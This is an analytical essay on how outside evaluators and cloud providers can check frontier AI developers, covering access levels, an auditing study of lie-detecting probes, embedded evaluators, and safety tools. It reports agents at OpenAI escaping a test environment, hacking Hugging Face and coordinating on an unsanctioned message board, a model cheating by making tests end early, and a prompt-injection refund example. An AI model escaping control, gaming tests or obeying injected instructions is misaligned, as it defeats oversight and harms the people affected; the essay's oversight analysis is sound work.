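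The developer also decides how much of the model an evaluator can see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that even black-box access varies. A developer may supply a "helpful-only" version, which it has not trained to refuse, or switch off the filters around the model. Without either of these, an evaluator who gets no help with a dangerous task can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or a safeguard blocked the answer. Deeper access includes log-probabilities, which record how likely the model rated each token, and activations, the internal values the network computes as it processes an input. Some evaluators also want to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data, to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss.

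Time limits what an evaluator can do. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as the minimum for most model evaluations. In 2025, outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators mostly rely on existing tests and find only obvious problems, because they can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. But during a longer window, the developer may keep changing the model, so the version it releases may differ from the one the evaluators tested.

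Limits on the number of queries matter most for rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, an evaluator limited to 300 runs has a 26% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). With 3,000 runs, the chance is 95%.

A developer can also limit an evaluation's scope by giving evaluators access to a finished product but not to the models its own staff use, or to a model but not to the people who decided to release it. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, partly because a model can cause harm even if the developer never releases it.

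Confidentiality agreements determine with whom an evaluator may share its findings, including regulators and the company's own board. The developer may also redact the evaluator's report before publication. According to a person with knowledge of past dealings, cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), the information evaluators need to judge a model's risk can overlap with what developers regard as crucial intellectual property.

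The prospect of future access can influence evaluators even without a contract. Only Anthropic can grant access to its unreleased models, so even a well-funded evaluator has a reason to avoid offending it. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but it still needs developers' permission to test their unreleased models.

One case counts against the worry that evaluators must soften their findings to keep working with a developer. In May 2026, METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other faults, METR thought that a staff survey in the report was too small and badly framed to provide much evidence about risk. METR staff still began working inside Anthropic three months later. This shows that criticism need not end a relationship, but it does not show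 how often evaluators soften their findings, because the public cannot see when they do.

### What limited access costs

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) measured how much these limits matter and whether one resource can replace another. Goyal, Cen and Ho trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied how much of the target model a probe could access, how many queries it got, and how many parameters it had. The number of parameters stood in for the auditor's computing power. They ran every combination 64 times with different random choices.

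A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and those between the input and output are called hidden layers. The probes with the least access received only the final output. Those with more access also received the score or probabilities behind it, and each further increase in access added one hidden layer, starting with the one nearest the output.

The first task was to measure a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

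Δ = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |

The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data and deliberately gave them gaps of different sizes. For each estimate, a probe saw between 4 and 100 queries. More queries and larger probes reduced the error much more than deeper access did. The gap is a property of the outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from the outputs alone but needs to see enough of them.

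The second task simulated a dishonest developer who returns the model's answer to a different input from the one the auditor asked about. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 classifiers and picked substitute inputs that reversed the prediction while leaving the model's confidence about the same. Probes given only the prediction did no better than guessing, however many queries they had. Probes given more of the network did better. Adding the layer nearest the input helped even when a probe already had the other layers, probably because that layer keeps information about the input that later layers lose. A developer can easily swap one answer, but faking consistent internal values to match it is harder.

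The third task was to detect lies told by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Some prompts instructed the model to answer truthfully and others to deceive. The probe had to identify the lies without access to that instruction.

The measure of success for the second and third tasks is AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen dishonest answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect probe would score 1.

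| Task | With the output only | Gain from deeper access | Gain from more queries | Gain from a larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | Quite accurate with 100 queries and a large probe | Error falls by 0.01–0.03 | Error falls by 0.04–0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters | Error falls by 0.02–0.10 |
| Manipulated answers | AUROC of about 0.50 | AUROC rises by about 0.19 in total | Helps up to about 100 queries per model, mainly with deeper access | Little beyond the smallest probes |
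| Lies | AUROC of 0.78–0.91, depending on the model | AUROC rises by 0.13 with one hidden layer, then by 0.01 or less per layer | AUROC rises by 0.17 without hidden layers and by 0.06 with them | AUROC rises by at most 0.035 |

In lie detection, a large amount of data came close to replacing access to a model's hidden layers. The average AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. How much extra data could make up for missing layers depended on the model, and for Mistral's model it could do so completely.

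The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not seen in training. With full access and the most data, AUROC fell from an average of 0.99 to 0.67. In one setting, where models gave a different answer under pressure than in neutral conditions, the probes for two of the models performed close to chance. More data often made these results slightly worse, as did more access for some kinds of lie, perhaps because the probes learned details specific to the lies in their training set. An evaluator with generous access can therefore still wrongly trust a detector that works only on the kinds of lie it was trained on.

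The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs each, so the results are weak evidence about a model like Claude. The charts also show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, which makes every combination look better than an auditor could expect from a single attempt. And the probes could not use earlier answers to choose their next question, whereas human evaluators do. The contrast between the tasks is more reliable than the exact figures, because it follows from where the relevant information is. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier auditing exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not.

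Developers and evaluators can use these results to negotiate access. A developer that won't reveal a model's internals can offer more queries for a fairness audit without weakening the result much. If the evaluator is looking for lies, access to a single layer may be enough. But if the evaluator doubts that the developer is returning genuine answers, more black-box queries can't replace access to the model's internals.

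### Three proposed levels of access

The EU code provides for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it in technical terms. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, which they match to three standards in the code.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it may be suitable | Standard in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: prompts and replies | Minimal, such as the model's standing instructions and a list of safeguards | Minor updates, or models with low systemic risk | Best practice |
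| AL2 | Grey-box: also log-probabilities, some activations and fine-tuning | Substantial, such as the developer's test methods and how well its filters work | Releases with a large jump in capability | State of the art |
| AL3 | White-box: all activations, control over how fine-tuning changes the model, and direct tests of its safety filters | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports and transcripts | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the evaluation | More innovative processes |

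The hidden layer that helped most in lie detection would already be available at AL2, so on that task, moving from AL1 to AL2 would bring most of the benefit and the extra activations at AL3 would add little. But Goyal and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, which Charnock and colleagues value because it can reveal dangerous abilities that prompting alone does not.

Access levels describe what a developer provides, but readers of the final report also need to know how much the evaluator had to rely on the developer's unverified claims. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale of four assurance levels to measure this. They put the best current practice at the first level and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and nobody yet has the technology or organisation to reach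 the top two levels.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face over several days, coordinating through an unsanctioned message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was the only outside investigation. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

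According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July and covered the rest in its own report. Goyal and colleagues list further limits: the investigators and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions in advance, OpenAI could redact anything non-public, and the investigators could not query the main model involved.

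In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one reader criticised that last limit, noting that the missing model was responsible for 95% of the activity. The reader also noted that the investigators had used an AI model implicated in the incident to analyse the transcripts. A defender replied that OpenAI had twice let the investigators come back for more information when their original access was insufficient.

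The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation requires the ability to run every model involved, recreate the behaviour in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, investigators could also have a model retrained without some of its data to find out what caused the behaviour. Transcripts show what the agents did, but investigators have to run the agents to find out whether they would do it again under other conditions.

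Redaction mattered much less than scope and access in this case. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, believes a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluation is meant to give outsiders more time and wider access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host evaluators with employee-like access and compared them to supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Reuters reported that he also said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later.

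Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, for fear of exposing trade secrets. Both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Anthropic replied that its established evaluators decide their own methods and what to publish, but that it reserves the right to review and approve reports by new firms until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI said that it cuts confidential details rather than approving reports as a whole, and that evaluators can disclose large cuts.

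Anthropic announced its terms for METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

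For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

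Readers can't easily check the conclusion from what remains after the redactions. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the public figures, Anthropic's own capability index suggests a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative methods. The estimate is 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers who find 1.4 more plausible than 2 can't check whether METR read that evidence correctly.

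OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four embedded assessors, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Four assessors can examine more than one could and can compare their conclusions, but each must still work within an agreed scope.

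### Who counts as independent

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets a stricter standard than these agreements. Under its conditions, developers should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them or make payment depend on their findings. Each developer should embed several organisations and let them report their disagreements. Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the company's board, have the same access as highly privileged employees, and be protected from lawsuits and loss of funding if their findings are unwelcome. Developers could redact reports only for a limited time and to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

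METR's work at Anthropic meets some of these conditions, since METR took no payment and could tell readers about the redactions. The condition on redaction is harder to assess, because "critical interests in intellectual property" could be read to cover most of what Anthropic removed. A developer and an evaluator could both accept this condition and still disagree about which redactions it allows.

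Accenture's position is different because Anthropic pays it. The Forum's conditions allow fees as long as they don't depend on the findings, but a firm that hopes to keep a client has a reason to please it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better.

An evaluator that takes no money can have other ties to AI companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever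 it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor.

The objection about authority is the strongest of these. METR can inform the public, but it can't order Anthropic to do anything. The Forum's letter doesn't give it that power, and only a law could. The objection about social ties is reasonable but harder to weigh. METR criticised Anthropic's risk report despite those ties. In its letter, the Forum asks evaluators to disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest, but it doesn't specify which friendships or shared offices would disqualify them. A strict rule would exclude many of the few people with the necessary skills, since they tend to have worked or trained with people at the leading developers.

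Some supporters of embedding work for organisations that would benefit from wider demand for audits. The signatories include the heads of several evaluation organisations, and Brundage and colleagues include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

Independence doesn't make an evaluator competent. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the science of evaluation and the field's independence. Commenting on METR's new access, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

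Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that developers' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. She concludes that evaluators should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Unlike a verdict alone, even one from an honest evaluator, published evidence would let other scientists check the reasoning, other developers copy safety methods that work, and the public tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

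### What developers have reason to keep secret

Anthropic argues that some safety information should stay confidential because it would help malicious users, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. It presents evaluators as a way around this problem, since they can examine confidential material and publish reasoned conclusions about it.

Charnock and colleagues warn that outsiders can use log-probabilities to work out parts of a model's design, and that a helpful-only model could assist a cyberattack. They add that a record of successful attempts to defeat a safety filter would help anyone who stole the record, and that evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. They think developers can probably manage most of these risks by running tests through an API that keeps the weights on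 their own servers, or by using temporary accounts, activity logs and supervised reading rooms.

The trade-secret argument is weaker against giving evaluators access than against letting them publish without limits. FTC staff found that cloud companies already had access to their partner developers' models and development methods. But business partners keep what they learn to themselves, while evaluators aim to publish.

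Redactions are hardest to judge when the information is both commercially valuable and dangerous to release. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. A company has a commercial reason to do that, but someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast could make the same redactions for safety reasons. Cotra wants developers to learn from each other's safety work, but the details of that work can sometimes reveal how to build a more capable model.

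An evaluator could settle some of these disputes by giving the full report to people who don't publish it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators should receive the unredacted version. Someone besides the developer could then judge whether a redaction hid a trade secret or embarrassing information. This would not help outside scientists who want to check the evidence.

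Some precautions could weaken evaluation. According to Reuters, the companies and evaluators have discussed having staff watch embedded teams, and barring evaluators at one developer from working at another at the same time. An employee may be less candid with an evaluator if a colleague is watching. A ban on overlapping work would make it harder to compare developers and, because there are few experts, would leave fewer available to evaluate each one. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a ban would have to apply to individuals rather than whole organisations.

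### Do more integrated developers give less access?

If integration makes developers more secretive, Google should give evaluators less access than Anthropic or OpenAI. It is unclear in theory whether this would happen, because all three companies have conflicting incentives. Google has more to lose from a bad finding, which could hurt sales of cloud services and office software as well as the model, but it also has more products that would benefit from a good one. Anthropic and OpenAI depend more heavily on their models and on outside investors, so they have reason to seek an evaluator's reassurance but also to fear a bad finding.

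The broadest comparison available shows no difference between integrated and non-integrated developers in whether they give evaluators access. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, as well as non-public information, including how the companies used these models internally. Google, which designs its own chips and runs a major cloud, took part in the same exercise as two developers that rent their computing power. Integration therefore does not prevent access, but a list of participants doesn't show whether METR could do as much with Google's models as with Anthropic's.

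Embedded evaluation seems to show the opposite pattern, since the agreements described above are with Anthropic and OpenAI, the two least integrated firms. The stack has seven major developers, excluding Nvidia, whose models anyone can test. Seven firms form 21 possible pairs, so if the other five (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and SpaceX) had signed no such agreement, the chance that two signatories picked at random would be the two least integrated firms is 1 in 21, or about 5%. That would be striking, but one more agreement would make the pattern unremarkable. If Google had also signed, the chance that three signatories picked at random would include those two firms would be 5 in 35, or about 14%.

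Even the 5% would overstate the evidence, because it is valid only if each firm decided independently. OpenAI made its promise days after Anthropic did, and the two compete for the same customers, staff and investors. Other differences from Google could also explain the agreements. OpenAI had just had a serious incident, and both companies were under pressure to reassure investors. The Forum's letter cites public support for embedding from the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and from Elon Musk, so more agreements may follow.

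Comparing one firm with itself over time avoids some of these differences. Anthropic became much more closely tied to cloud companies between 2025 and late 2026, as its purchase commitments grew more than tenfold. Over the same period, its evaluators' access grew from about a week with a new model to eleven weeks inside the company. If such ties made developers more secretive, one would expect access to shrink. But Anthropic's models also became more capable and public concern grew, and either could have outweighed any effect of the cloud contracts.

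A better test would record what the same evaluator requested from each developer and what it received, including the depth and length of access, the query limits and the share of evidence that the developer redacted. Most of this information would be in contracts, which are rarely public. Public announcements mainly cover requests that developers granted, so a developer that refused evaluators would look much like one that was never asked.

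## Cloud providers that host, fund or own the models they could help check

Any developer of a closed model can refuse an evaluator, whether or not it owns a cloud. A separate cloud company could weaken that power because it may host a copy of the model that outsiders can use, keeps its own records of how much computing the developer buys, and sells computing power that evaluators need. The table shows how each of these checks changes as the ties between the cloud company and the developer grow closer.

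| Check | Unrelated cloud | Cloud with shares in the developer | Cloud and developer in one firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second route to the model | A second company can say yes, within the developer's terms | The second company loses money if the findings are bad | No second company |
| Reports on training | The cloud's records can contradict the developer's | The records remain, but the cloud has more to lose by reporting | The firm reports on itself |
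| Evaluator's computing power | The supplier cares little about the result | The supplier gains from a good result | The supplier is the firm under evaluation |

### Testing Claude through another company's cloud

Anyone with an Amazon Bedrock account can send prompts to Claude and keep the replies without negotiating an evaluation contract. But this is black-box access to a released model with its usual safeguards, and some tests need deeper access.

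Anthropic is the seller of Claude on Amazon Bedrock, although Amazon runs the service. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* binds Claude's users to the August 2025 version of Anthropic's commercial terms. Customers own their outputs, but they may not reverse engineer the service or use it to build a competing product. They must also answer reasonable questions from Anthropic about who they are and what they are doing. Anthropic can end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, and can suspend a customer sooner if it reasonably believes the customer is attacking the service or breaking its usage policy. An evaluator testing whether Claude will help with a cyberattack looks much like a criminal seeking that help, so a developer might suspend the account even if it has no wish to silence anyone.

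In its general service terms, Amazon Web Services (AWS, 2026) allows customers to benchmark its services, but anyone who discloses a result must include everything needed to repeat the test and give AWS the same information. This helps other scientists check the work, but it is a problem for biosecurity evaluators, whose questions may be dangerous to publish, and for anyone whose test loses its value once developers can train on it. AWS classes Claude as third-party content, so it is unclear whether the benchmarking clause covers Claude or only Amazon's own services. The rules for previews are stricter. AWS owns whatever testers observe and treats even the existence of a preview as confidential.

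An archived version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* requires customers who use Claude on Google's cloud to follow Google's policies as well as Anthropic's.

Suppose Anthropic and Amazon would each refuse a particular evaluator 20% of the time, independently of each other. If Amazon alone decided who could use Anthropic's models through its Bedrock cloud service, both companies would refuse the evaluator only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. But Anthropic can cut off Bedrock customers too, so the evaluator loses all access whenever Anthropic refuses, which is 20% of the time, the same as if Bedrock did not exist.

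The cloud route was more useful for privacy. Under the archived terms, hosting Claude on Amazon's or Google's cloud gives Anthropic no access to customers' content there. AWS may tell a model's developer about a customer's use but not share the content, so an evaluator could keep its questions from the developer. It could also send the same prompts through Anthropic's API and through Bedrock to test whether Anthropic gave known evaluators unusually careful answers. Suppose Claude refused a set of dangerous requests 90% of the time on one route and 80% on the other, with 1,000 runs on each. Chance would be a very unlikely explanation, since the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 percentage points, but different filters on the two routes could still explain the gap.

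Customers who use Anthropic's strongest models through AWS have lost much of that privacy. *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic*, a June 2026 forum post by TomAnthony, quotes an AWS notice about data retention for Anthropic's Mythos and later models. To use these models, customers must agree to let their data leave AWS's "data and security boundary". Anthropic uses the data to look for misuse that no single exchange would reveal, and normally deletes it after 30 days. AWS changed its terms again in September but kept the consent requirement, according to the *Provision record* from ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to contracts. AWS also offers a separate product, Claude Platform on AWS, in which Anthropic processes everything outside Amazon's cloud and Amazon handles the billing.

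By contrast, AWS itself sells Alibaba's Qwen models on Bedrock, with published licences and weights that anyone can download. An evaluator that loses its Bedrock account can run the same model elsewhere. So for a released model, open weights protect an evaluator better than an independent cloud does.

These contracts show what AWS and Anthropic are allowed to do to an evaluator. This section does not cover Google's and Microsoft's terms, or whether any cloud company has blocked an evaluation or enabled one that a developer opposed.

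### How a minority stake changes the cloud company's choice

Suppose the developer's terms did let the cloud company decide alone. In the previous section's example, a report lowered the developer's value by 6 on average (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 50 = −6), before the cost of letting the evaluator in. Suppose also that the cloud company would earn 0.5 from the evaluator's business.

A cloud company with no shares in the developer gains 0.5 by accepting the evaluator. One that owns 15% also bears 15% of the developer's expected loss of 6, or 0.9, so it would lose 0.4 overall and has a reason to refuse. If the cloud company and the developer are one firm, it would lose 5.5. The cloud company breaks even when its stake equals its profit from the evaluator divided by the developer's expected loss, here 0.5/6, or about 8%.

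The numbers are invented, but evaluators are small customers, so the real break-even stake could be even lower. Voting rights make no difference, because Amazon can turn away its own customers without a vote at Anthropic.

A cloud company that owns no shares in a model's developer still isn't neutral, because it earns money from hosting the model. A bad report about Claude would cost the host less if customers moved to another model on the same cloud, so a host that offers many models has less reason to protect any one of them. An unrelated host for Anthropic is hard to find among the three largest clouds, because Amazon and Google own shares in it and Microsoft has a large contract to supply it.

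Google both develops Gemini and hosts it on Google Cloud, so no separate company makes the second decision. Google may sell the model through several products with different privacy terms, but an evaluator it wants to exclude has no other host to ask.

### What a cloud company could report

Cloud companies could also tell a government who is training large models. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea into a full proposal, building on a US executive order from October 2023. It compares cloud companies to banks, which must verify customers' identities and keep records to prevent money laundering. Under the proposal, cloud companies would protect models from theft, record large uses of computing power, verify some of what customers tell regulators, and in some cases cut off customers who break the rules.

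The proposal relies mainly on information that cloud companies already have, such as bills and basic data on how customers use the hardware. From this a cloud company can probably tell training from inference and estimate how much computing a job consumed. Suppose a customer rents 30,000 chips for 100 days, each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the job uses 40% of that capacity:

30,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations

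This is just above 10²⁶, the main reporting threshold in the 2023 order. If the customer split the work equally between two cloud providers, each would handle about 5.2 × 10²⁵ and neither would have a reason to report it. Anthropic already buys from several providers for ordinary business reasons, so a regulator would have to add up their reports.

Heim and colleagues found that even a cloud company unrelated to the developer could not confirm what data a model was trained on, or whether the developer had run a particular safety evaluation, without direct access to its code and data. The cloud company could, however, report that a developer had trained a very large model. Heim and colleagues hoped that "confidential computing" would eventually let developers prove what data they had used and which evaluations they had run without revealing the rest of their code and data.

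An unrelated cloud company's records are valuable because the developer didn't write them. If a developer declares only half of its training, the cloud company's bills will show the rest. But a cloud company that reports a customer risks losing that customer's business, and if it also owns shares in the customer, they could lose value. A legal duty to report, backed by penalties, could outweigh both motives for staying silent, and the records would still come from a company other than the developer.

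When Google trains Gemini on its own cloud, there is no outside customer or bill from another company. Heim and colleagues foresaw this and wanted the same duties to apply to internal computing, so that developers could not avoid them by using their own data centers. Extending the duties closes the legal gap, but the regulator would still get both the developer's declaration and the cloud's record from the same firm.

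### The reporting duty that never arrived

The US government came closest to imposing such a duty in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed a new rule for cloud companies. Gibson Dunn's *US Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024) explains that American providers would have had to report any transaction with a foreign customer that they knew could lead to the training of a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. Being aware of a high probability of this would have counted as knowledge, so a company could not have avoided the duty by choosing not to look.

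The rule rested partly on the 2023 executive order, which was repealed in January 2025, according to Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). In March 2025, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as proposed. Even if it had taken effect, it would not have covered American developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Heim and colleagues had wanted the records to cover domestic customers too.

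Lawmakers have since concentrated on Chinese companies that rent chips they are not allowed to buy. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, and it was still waiting for a Senate vote in late July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). It would let the Commerce Department restrict foreigners' remote use of controlled chips. In November the department issued its own rule without waiting for the Senate. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that advanced chips now need a licence if they are for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026), the department's export-control bureau, described the aim as stopping companies from using remote computing to get around existing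 restrictions. The rule regulates who may use the chips, but gives a government no information about whether an American developer's new model is safe.

American law may discourage cloud companies from volunteering information. *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) says companies generally may not disclose customers' content or records to the government. The bill, introduced in June, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse by customers linked to foreign adversaries, but it would not help a company worried about a domestic developer.

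A broader duty could also face a constitutional challenge. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, argues that requiring cloud companies to decrypt user data, or to build the means to do so, raises concerns under the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, and the First, which protects speech. This objection is weaker against using the basic records that Heim and colleagues wanted to use than against inspecting a customer's code and data to find out which tests the customer ran.

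### Who pays for an evaluator's computing

Evaluators need computing power to run the model under test, and they need other machines to build test environments, store transcripts and analyse results.

Only the developer of a closed model can make it cheaper to run. Under Anthropic's terms, its own rates apply to Claude on Amazon's and Google's clouds unless the parties agree otherwise, so changing clouds doesn't lower the price. Suppose a test needs 3,000 runs to catch a rare behaviour, each run uses 200,000 tokens, and a million tokens cost $10. The test then costs $6,000, and a set of 100 costs $600,000. METR could afford that, unlike many university researchers.

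Developers can give evaluators free tokens, as Anthropic did for METR, but an evaluator that relies on them has to cut back its work if the developer stops supplying them. Cash from another source is safer because the developer can't withdraw it after a critical report, even though the evaluator will pay much of it to the developer for tokens.

Evaluators can more easily get the other machines from someone else. If an evaluator of Claude rents them from an unrelated cloud company, its supplier has little stake in its findings. If Amazon gives it credits instead, its supplier profits when Claude sells well. A disclosure rule that covered only payments from the developer would miss this tie. Brundage and colleagues call for auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Both ideas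 would work better if they covered a developer's large shareholders, and credits as well as cash.

An evaluator that studies Gemini on machines rented from Google depends on one company for access to the model, computing power and storage of its unpublished results. Cloud contracts offer some protection. AWS, for example, promises not to use customers' content or individual usage data to compete with their products. But a developer that read an evaluator's test questions would not be competing with the evaluator's products, so the evaluator would have to rely on data-protection terms and its own encryption. It can avoid most of this risk by renting from another cloud, and would then depend on Google only for access to Gemini.

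### What one firm can do that several cannot

Separating the cloud from the developer can also make misuse harder to detect. Suppose a criminal divides a hacking project into 30 requests and sends ten through Anthropic's API, ten through Amazon and ten through Google. Under the older privacy terms, Anthropic could read only the first ten, and each might look harmless. The data retention that weakened evaluators' privacy in 2026 was meant to address this kind of problem. A firm that runs the model and every cloud that offers it could combine the logs without another company's consent, though its promises to customers might still limit what it could read.

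Integration also helps when a developer discovers a dangerous flaw in a released model. If the model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer can shut it down without having to withdraw it from other hosts. The developer can also keep the weights in fewer places, which gives thieves fewer targets, and a regulator has one company to hold responsible. Anthropic's terms, by contrast, disclaim responsibility for the cloud platforms that host Claude, so after a failure a regulator might first have to establish whether the model or the host's software was at fault.

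A company that can stop a model may not be willing to. An integrated firm that shuts down its own best-selling model loses all the profit from it, whereas an unrelated host loses only its hosting income, and less if customers switch to another model on its platform. Separate companies can also get some of the benefits of integration by contract, as Amazon and Anthropic did when they agreed to share data, but an integrated firm can't use a contract to create a second company's records.

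Outside auditors could fill part of this gap. Brundage and colleagues want them to see how a company allocates its computing power, which at Google would include internal records that no customer receives. The auditors could compare those records with evidence from Google's suppliers, such as electricity companies. If each of the 30,000 chips in the earlier example drew one kilowatt, the training run would use 72 gigawatt-hours over 100 days, before cooling. If Google's records left out a run of that size, comparing them with its electricity bills might reveal the omission, unless the data centre was so large and busy that other work could explain the extra electricity.

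## Safety tools made by independent companies

Many companies that make safety tools are small and don't build models. They often compete with the firms that give them access to models, because AI developers and cloud companies also sell filters and tests. Those firms therefore have a commercial motive to shut them out of the market, a motive they lack with most independent evaluators.

### What the tools do

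Suppose a shop uses an AI agent that reads customers' emails and can issue refunds. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions to refund the sender $5,000. Security researchers call this prompt injection, because the attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads.

A filter might catch the hidden text before it reaches the model. A monitor watches what the agent does and could stop the refund. With a test suite, the shop could have sent the agent hundreds of such emails before launch and counted how many worked. Test suites also include jailbreaks, prompts written to get a model past its safeguards. An evaluation platform stores tests and results so that people can compare models.

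| Tool | What it needs | What would improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Prompts and replies, before they reach their destination | Word probabilities |
| Monitor | A log of the agent's actions, in time to stop them | The model's reasoning |
| Test suite | Many affordable queries to a version that doesn't change | Word probabilities, reasoning, and control over built-in filters |
| Evaluation platform | Similar access to every model it compares | Private storage for test questions |

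Word probabilities, or log-probabilities, can reveal doubt that doesn't show in the text. If a model recommends a dose of 50 mg, the sentence is the same whether the model gave "50" a probability of 98% or 35%. A filter that receives the probability can flag the doubtful answer immediately. Without it, the filter has to run the same question repeatedly and count the answers. Estimating a share of 35% with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes about 91 runs (0.35 × 0.65 / 0.05²). Withholding the probability can therefore raise rivals' costs by making a check many times more expensive. Even when the probability is available, it is imperfect evidence, because models can be confidently wrong.

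Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a monitor can search that text for signs of bad intent. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps. They trained a model at OpenAI on programming tasks, and it learned to cheat, for instance by making the tests end early instead of fixing the code. A monitor that read the model's reasoning as well as its actions caught 95% of the cheating, while one that saw only the actions caught 60%.

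Stable versions matter because test results go out of date when the model changes. Suppose 2% of 1,000 attacks succeed in March and 4% in April. The difference is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. But unless the supplier keeps old versions available and announces changes, the tester can't tell whether the model, its filter or its standing instructions changed.

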